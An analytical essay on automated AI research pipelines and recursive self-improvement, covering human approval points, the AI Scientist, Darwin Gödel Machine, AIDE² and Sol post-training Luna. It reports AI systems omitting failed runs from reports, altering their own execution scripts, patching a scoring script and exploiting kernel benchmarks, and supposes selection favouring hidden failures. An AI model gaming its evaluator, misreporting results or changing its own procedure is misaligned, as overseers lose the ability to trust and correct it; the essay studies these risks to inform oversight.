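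Suppose a company wants its small language models to keep their old skills when it trains them on new ones, and sets up six tools to study the problem. A literature searcher finds relevant papers, and an idea generator reads them and suggests ten fixes. A code writer turns one fix into a training program. An optimizer tunes the program's settings, an evaluator tests the trained model on old and new skills, and a report writer describes the result. Each tool has one job, though several may run on the same general language model.

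A person approves each of the five handovers between tools, then reads the report and decides what to investigate next. That makes six approvals.

The company might first let the searcher send its reading list straight to the idea generator. This changes little, because a person still chooses among the ideas. Letting the optimizer send its best settings straight to the evaluator is also fairly safe, provided the evaluator uses test data that the optimizer had no access to.

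Dropping the check on the code matters more. If the program doesn't carry out the remedy correctly, a bad result will count against an idea that nobody has tested. If the code writer also writes the evaluator's scoring script, it now determines what counts as success. Without the check on the evaluator's results, people first learn about an experiment from the finished report, which may leave out failed runs, as some agents' write-ups did in InnovationEval.

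Next, the company lets the idea generator choose which remedy to test, but each project still ends with a report and a human decision. Finally, the company sends each report back to the searcher, which starts another round. The chain is now a loop in which a result from the third round may determine what the system investigates in the thirtieth, even though none of the tools has gained a new ability.

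If the tools need 10 hours for a round and each approval adds an 8-hour wait, a round with one approval takes 18 hours.

| Approvals left | Hours per round | Rounds in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 58 | 12 |
| 5 | 50 | 14 |
| 4 | 42 | 17 |
| 3 | 34 | 21 |
| 2 | 26 | 28 |
| 1 | 18 | 40 |
| 0 | 10 | 72 |

Removing any one approval saves the same amount of time, but removing one of six raises the pace by 16%, while removing the only one left raises it by 80%. A company is therefore most tempted to drop an approval when it is the last. If the company kept human approval only for the choice of remedy and the decision about what to do next, it would more than double its original pace, and people would still direct the research.

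These figures assume short experiments, since approvals add little to a round that includes weeks of training. A company could also let the tools keep running while a person reviews their output and cancels anything that seems wrong. This avoids waiting for approval, but the work continues unreviewed if the person is busy.

### Five tests

The pipeline leads to five questions to ask about any chain of tools. For each question, the table gives the likely effect of handing that matter over to the system.

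| Test | Effect on speed | Effect on understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | Small, because people set goals rarely | People may not know what the work is for |
| Who picks the next experiment? | Large when experiments are short | People lose track of the process unless they study the logs |
| Do results persist and steer later work? | Large, because gains can build on one another | Explaining the latest result may require the whole history |
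| Can the system change its own procedure or evaluator? | A better procedure speeds up every later round, but a changed evaluator may only make progress look faster | People may not know how the search works or what its score means |
| Could someone stop it at a natural point? | Small, if pauses are few and short | Pauses give people time to catch up |

A natural stopping point is one where stopping wastes little work, such as after a report or before a large training run. People can usually switch off a system at other times, but they will be more reluctant if it means losing a month of computation.

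The tests don't give a simple yes or no. A hyperparameter tuner passes two of them because it uses earlier results to pick its next experiment, but it can only choose among settings on a list. The range of options matters as much as who chooses. A chain of tools is most like an agent when it can choose among many kinds of next step and bases the choice on what it has learned.

### The AI Scientist

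Sakana AI's AI Scientist comes close to covering the whole research pipeline. *The AI Scientist* (2024) introduced the original version, which started from a small working experiment that people had written. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes that version and a later one that writes its own starting code.

The original version builds an archive of ideas, rates each from 1 to 10 for interest, novelty and feasibility, and discards any that closely resemble published work. It then plans up to five experiments and runs them in order. If the code crashes, a coding assistant reads the error message and tries to fix the code, up to four times. The system keeps notes on each result and uses them to write the paper.

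The later version works through four stages: a basic test, tuning, the main experiments, and tests that remove one component at a time. In each stage, it tries many versions of the program, and a language model picks the best one as the starting point for the next stage. The first stage ends when a prototype runs, the second when training is stable and the program works on at least two datasets, and the other two when their computing budgets run out. An automated reviewer then reads the finished paper.

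With the organisers' permission, the team submitted three AI-generated papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI, but not which ones. One paper received an average score of 6.33, high enough for acceptance, and the other two scored too low. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and the team judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

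Scripps AI Enablement's directory entry *AI Scientist (Sakana)* classifies the system as fully autonomous. This is accurate for the writing of each paper, since nobody edited the ideas, code or text. But people selected the most promising outputs at every stage and chose which papers to submit, partly by checking that the code did what the idea required. Lu and colleagues note that without this selection the system would have produced the same papers, along with others, at greater cost. That is true, but someone would still have had to find the good paper in the larger set.

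The automated reviewer isn't yet a good substitute for that person. On papers too recent to be in its training data, its balanced accuracy was 66%, the same as for human reviewers in an earlier experiment. Balanced accuracy averages the share of good papers a reviewer accepts and the share of bad ones it rejects, so guessing would give 50%. Despite their equal scores, the automated and human reviewers tended to make opposite mistakes. The automated reviewer accepted 52% of the papers the conference had rejected, while the comparable figure for people was 17%. If 10 papers out of 100 deserved acceptance, the automated reviewer would accept about 8 of them along with 47 of the others, so a loop that built on every accepted paper would mostly be building on bad ones.

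The AI Scientist doesn't yet run such a loop. It uses results to guide later experiments within a paper, but doesn't base its next paper on those findings. In the University of British Columbia's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), Jeff Clune, one of the project's leaders, says that after more research the system could enable communities of AI agents that build on their own earlier discoveries.

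The system's designers also didn't intend it to alter its own procedure, but the 2024 version changed its own execution scripts, according to *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). A system that can write and run code may therefore be able to change parts of its procedure that its designers didn't intend it to change.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses its results to decide what to build next. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change would help. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced them with tests in *Darwin Gödel Machine*.

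The system starts with one simple coding agent, a program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. It then repeats four steps:

1. It chooses a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent's records of failed tasks suggest a new feature.
3. The parent adds this feature to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

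The third step makes the process recursive, because an agent that gets better at programming should also get better at improving its own program, although the language model never changes.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in a sample from SWE-bench, up from 20%. Its improvements included editing part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and making several attempts at a task and choosing the best. The same improvements raised a different language model's score from 19% to 59.5%. When the original agent made all the modifications, progress soon levelled off, which is good evidence that the recursion helped. Keeping the archive also helped, because the line of agents that led to the winner included two that scored lower than their parents, and a search that always built on the current best would have abandoned them.

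By the definition used here, the Darwin Gödel Machine is a narrow research optimizer that works only on its own code. A system can therefore improve itself recursively without doing open-ended research, although in this case the abilities of the unchanged language model limited the gains, and one run took about two weeks.

People set the tests and the rule for choosing parents, but later systems have changed some of these parts. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by how well its descendants do, which rewards agents that produce better ones. In *Hyperagents* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues let the system rewrite the procedure that proposes improvements, which the original had kept fixed. The system added a memory and a way of tracking its performance. A procedure it had developed on paper reviewing and robotics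 then worked well for grading mathematics, so the system had learned something general about making improvements. People still set the evaluation, and the team doesn't claim to have shown self-accelerating progress.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could make an agent's internal logic too complex to interpret. Their archive offers some protection because it shows which parent agent each change came from. A person could read the whole history of 80 agents, but reading that of 80,000 would be much harder.

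### Research agents that improve research agents

AIDE², from the company Weco AI, applies the same idea to research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao et al., 2026) describes its two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent edits a program to raise the program's score, for example by improving how it trains a model, until the agent has used up a fixed budget. In the outer loop, another agent tries to improve the research agent itself. It reads the code and grades of earlier versions, rewrites the best one and tests the result.

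An agent's grade is

g = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T

where *T* is the number of tasks and each *r* is the score of the agent's chosen solution on test data that it never saw. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best on the scores that agents could see. A loop that relied on the visible scores would have been misled by them.

In eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Two other runs accepted only two and four rewrites. The final agent from the main run also did at least as well as the engineers' agent on four sets of tasks not used in the selection. It did much better on the weather forecasting set, but that set had only one task, attempted three times.

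The process was recursive only in the sense that each accepted rewrite became the starting point for the next. The engineers' agent proposed every rewrite in the main run, and the improved agents never took over that job. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, each parent edits itself.

Srikanth and colleagues put an improved agent in charge of the outer loop in three runs and the engineers' agent in charge of three others, all starting from the same point. The final grades averaged 0.780 and 0.782, respectively. The improved agent seemed to reach that level sooner, but three runs each are too few to tell. So AIDE² has shown that a loop can produce better research agents, but not that those agents are better at producing their successors, which acceleration would require.

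One rewrite affected part of the evaluation. The scoring script for one task crashed whenever a single test case failed, and the agent added a patch that prevented this. The patch was helpful and the agent explained it clearly, but it also showed that the system could influence its evaluator. A less helpful patch could have raised the grade without improving the agent.

The improved agents also exploited the scoring less often. In 38 kernel tests, Srikanth and colleagues counted a kernel as an exploit if it was faster by itself but crashed or lost more than half its gain in a real training program. The exploit rate fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for the engineers' agent. That is about nine fewer exploits than before the improvement and about three fewer than the engineers' agent, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance.

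People can read the final agent's code, but Srikanth and colleagues don't know which parts make it work. One rule is meant to stop the agent from choosing a solution that scored well by luck, but when they replayed the rule on past runs, it had never changed a choice. It may have been kept because it was added alongside a useful change. Ineffective code like this can accumulate over successive rounds, so even a short, well-documented history may not explain why the final agent works.

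### Sol and Luna

In July 2026, OpenAI announced that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had post-trained Luna, a smaller model in the same family. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, a researcher gave Sol a "fairly under-specified prompt" to find the right training configurations, choose suitable chips, start the training script and check that everything was running properly. One OpenAI researcher said that a team of senior researchers might previously have done this work, and that "the automated researcher is pretty close".

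Jason Liu, also at OpenAI, later made the achievement sound more modest. He said that most of the configuration already existed from Sol's own post-training, and that the job was to adapt it to a smaller model and run it. Liu estimated that this would otherwise have taken two researchers perhaps two extra weeks, but he still called the achievement "a huge deal".

Both descriptions can be fair. With separate tools, a person would have had to pass the configuration to whoever chose the chips, and then to whoever launched the run. Sol did it all from one request, without those handovers. But people had already made most of the research decisions when they designed Sol's training. Luna was also smaller and cheaper than Sol, so Sol wasn't designing a more capable successor.

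OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), reports that Sol scored 57.9% on an internal index of self-improvement tasks, up from 41.7% for GPT-5.5. The tasks include debugging research systems, speeding up kernels and improving another model. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places all three models in the family below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. According to R&D World, METR also concluded that Sol doesn't enable fully automated AI R&D.

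| Test | AI Scientist | Darwin Gödel Machine | AIDE² | Sol training Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | People chose the theme, and the system chose the question | People | People | People |
| Who picked the next experiment? | The system, with people filtering its output in the workshop trial | The system | The system | Sol, mostly within an existing recipe |
| Did results steer later work? | Within one paper | Throughout the run | Throughout the run | OpenAI describes no later round |
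| Could it change its procedure or evaluator? | Not by design, but it altered its execution scripts | Its own code, but not the tests | The research agent's code, and in one case a scoring script | Not part of the job |
| Where could people stop it? | After any stage or paper | After any new agent | After any rewrite | Before the launch or after the run |

No system in the table passes every test. The AI Scientist has the most freedom to choose its question, but its discoveries don't accumulate. The two self-improving systems accumulate their gains, but people defined what counts as a gain. Sol probably has the broadest abilities of the four but had one of the most limited jobs.

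### Whether a system of services can be a single agent

Drexler argues in the 2019 report that a system of services is not equivalent to one agent pursuing a goal, even if every service is highly intelligent and perfectly rational. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anything whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. Drexler says these conditions are too easy to meet for the theorem to imply that a very capable system must be pursuing some large goal in the world. A system that never acts meets them, and so does one that acts only once, because it never makes a second choice that could conflict with the first.

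A system made of rational parts isn't necessarily rational, because there is no standard way to combine the parts' utility functions. For example, if three services vote on which of experiments A, B and C to run, a majority can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, even though each service ranks the three consistently.

| Service | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea generator | A | B | C |
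| Evaluator | B | C | A |
| Budget controller | C | A | B |

Each service has a consistent ranking, but A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C, and C beats A. The system as a whole therefore has no consistent ranking, and no utility function describes its choices. Drexler adds that people can question each service separately, which they couldn't do if the system were a single agent.

Even if all this is true, agency could still come from the loop as a whole rather than from its parts. A loop that tries many changes and keeps those that improve a result will move towards that result, whatever its parts are like. Evolution, for example, produced animals that pursue goals even though their parts have none. Drexler largely concedes the possibility. He accepts that people could combine services into a fully general agent and that evolutionary pressure can turn simpler systems into powerful agents,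 so he writes that the unintended emergence of troublesome agents "must be a real concern".

The self-improving systems support part of the objection. The easiest way to predict which rewrites AIDE² will keep is to check which ones raise its score, whether one program or fifty do the work. The voting example doesn't help Drexler here, because AIDE² accepts or rejects every change by a single fixed score, which gives a collection of services the consistent ranking it might otherwise lack.

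But selecting for a result is weaker than pursuing a goal by any available means. An agent determined to raise its grade might try to get a bigger budget or stop people from ending the run. The AIDE² loop had a fixed budget and gave no credit for avoiding a shutdown, so there is no reason to expect it to resist one. This could change if people ended only the runs that looked unpromising, because selection would then favour anything that made a run look promising, including reports that left out failures.

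Drexler also argues that people can easily prevent services from colluding, because a fixed program can't negotiate or adapt its behaviour to suit another. This is a good reason to keep an evaluator fixed and separate from the system it judges. But an optimizer can still find and exploit a flaw in a fixed evaluator, because this doesn't require the evaluator's cooperation. The argument also doesn't cover programs that the system can rewrite.

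Drexler's argument therefore refutes the claim that highly capable services must add up to an agent, but it can't establish that any particular system of services isn't one. Inspecting the parts one at a time can't rule out agency, as the objection shows, though it doesn't follow that every closed loop has broad or dangerous goals. In the worked pipeline, the six approvals are Drexler's separate points of access. They still exist after the company stops using them, so a person could start checking again, but until someone does, the pipeline runs much as a single agent would.

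### Whether the coordinator has to be general

All these systems need something to decide what happens next. Ngo expected that an overseer able to coordinate many tools would need a broad understanding of the world, but a simple rule often works well for tasks with a fixed score.

*Frontis-MA1* (2026), from Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University, describes a fairly small language model trained to draft, improve, debug and combine machine-learning programs. A separate search program chooses each operation and the programs to apply it to, based on the programs' quality, recent progress and novelty. On a set of past data-science contests, training raised the model's average medal rate from 39% to 61%, and a stronger version of the search raised it to 71%, higher than GPT-5.5 achieved in Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent.

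The developers also compared their standard search program with Codex and Claude Code, general agents in which the model itself largely decides what to do next. The search program did better with all four frontier models tested. A general coordinator may therefore be a disadvantage in this kind of work, perhaps because it settles too early on one approach, as the agent in the hyperparameter experiment did.

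AIDE² arrived at a similar arrangement by itself. The original agent always worked on its highest-scoring program. The improved one chooses among five broad strategies, such as cautious changes or a complete rewrite, mostly using a formula from 2002. In its standard form, the formula picks the strategy with the highest value of

average score + √(2 · ln N / n)

where *N* is the number of attempts so far and *n* is the number that used this strategy. Suppose one strategy has averaged 0.70 over 16 attempts and another 0.60 over 4. Their values are about 1.31 and 1.82, so the less familiar strategy gets the next attempt despite its lower average. A general agent chose this rule and wrote the code for it, but the rule itself needs no general ability. Once somebody has built a good coordinator, running it can be a narrow job.

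Such rules choose from a list of possible next steps that somebody has to write. The AI Scientist's manager always runs its four stages in the same order, and Lu and colleagues report that the papers often have undeveloped ideas or code that doesn't implement the main idea correctly. Moving on to the next stage can't fix either problem. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied had more freedom to change course but still abandoned their ideas too soon, so a general coordinator isn't necessarily a good one.

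In the example pipeline, a fixed rule could manage the tests of all ten remedies. But if all ten failed, the remedies might be wrong, the code might be faulty, or the evaluator might be testing skills the models never had. Finding out which would take a coordinator that could question any part of the pipeline, including the goal. For now, the need for such a coordinator is the strongest reason to keep a person in the loop.
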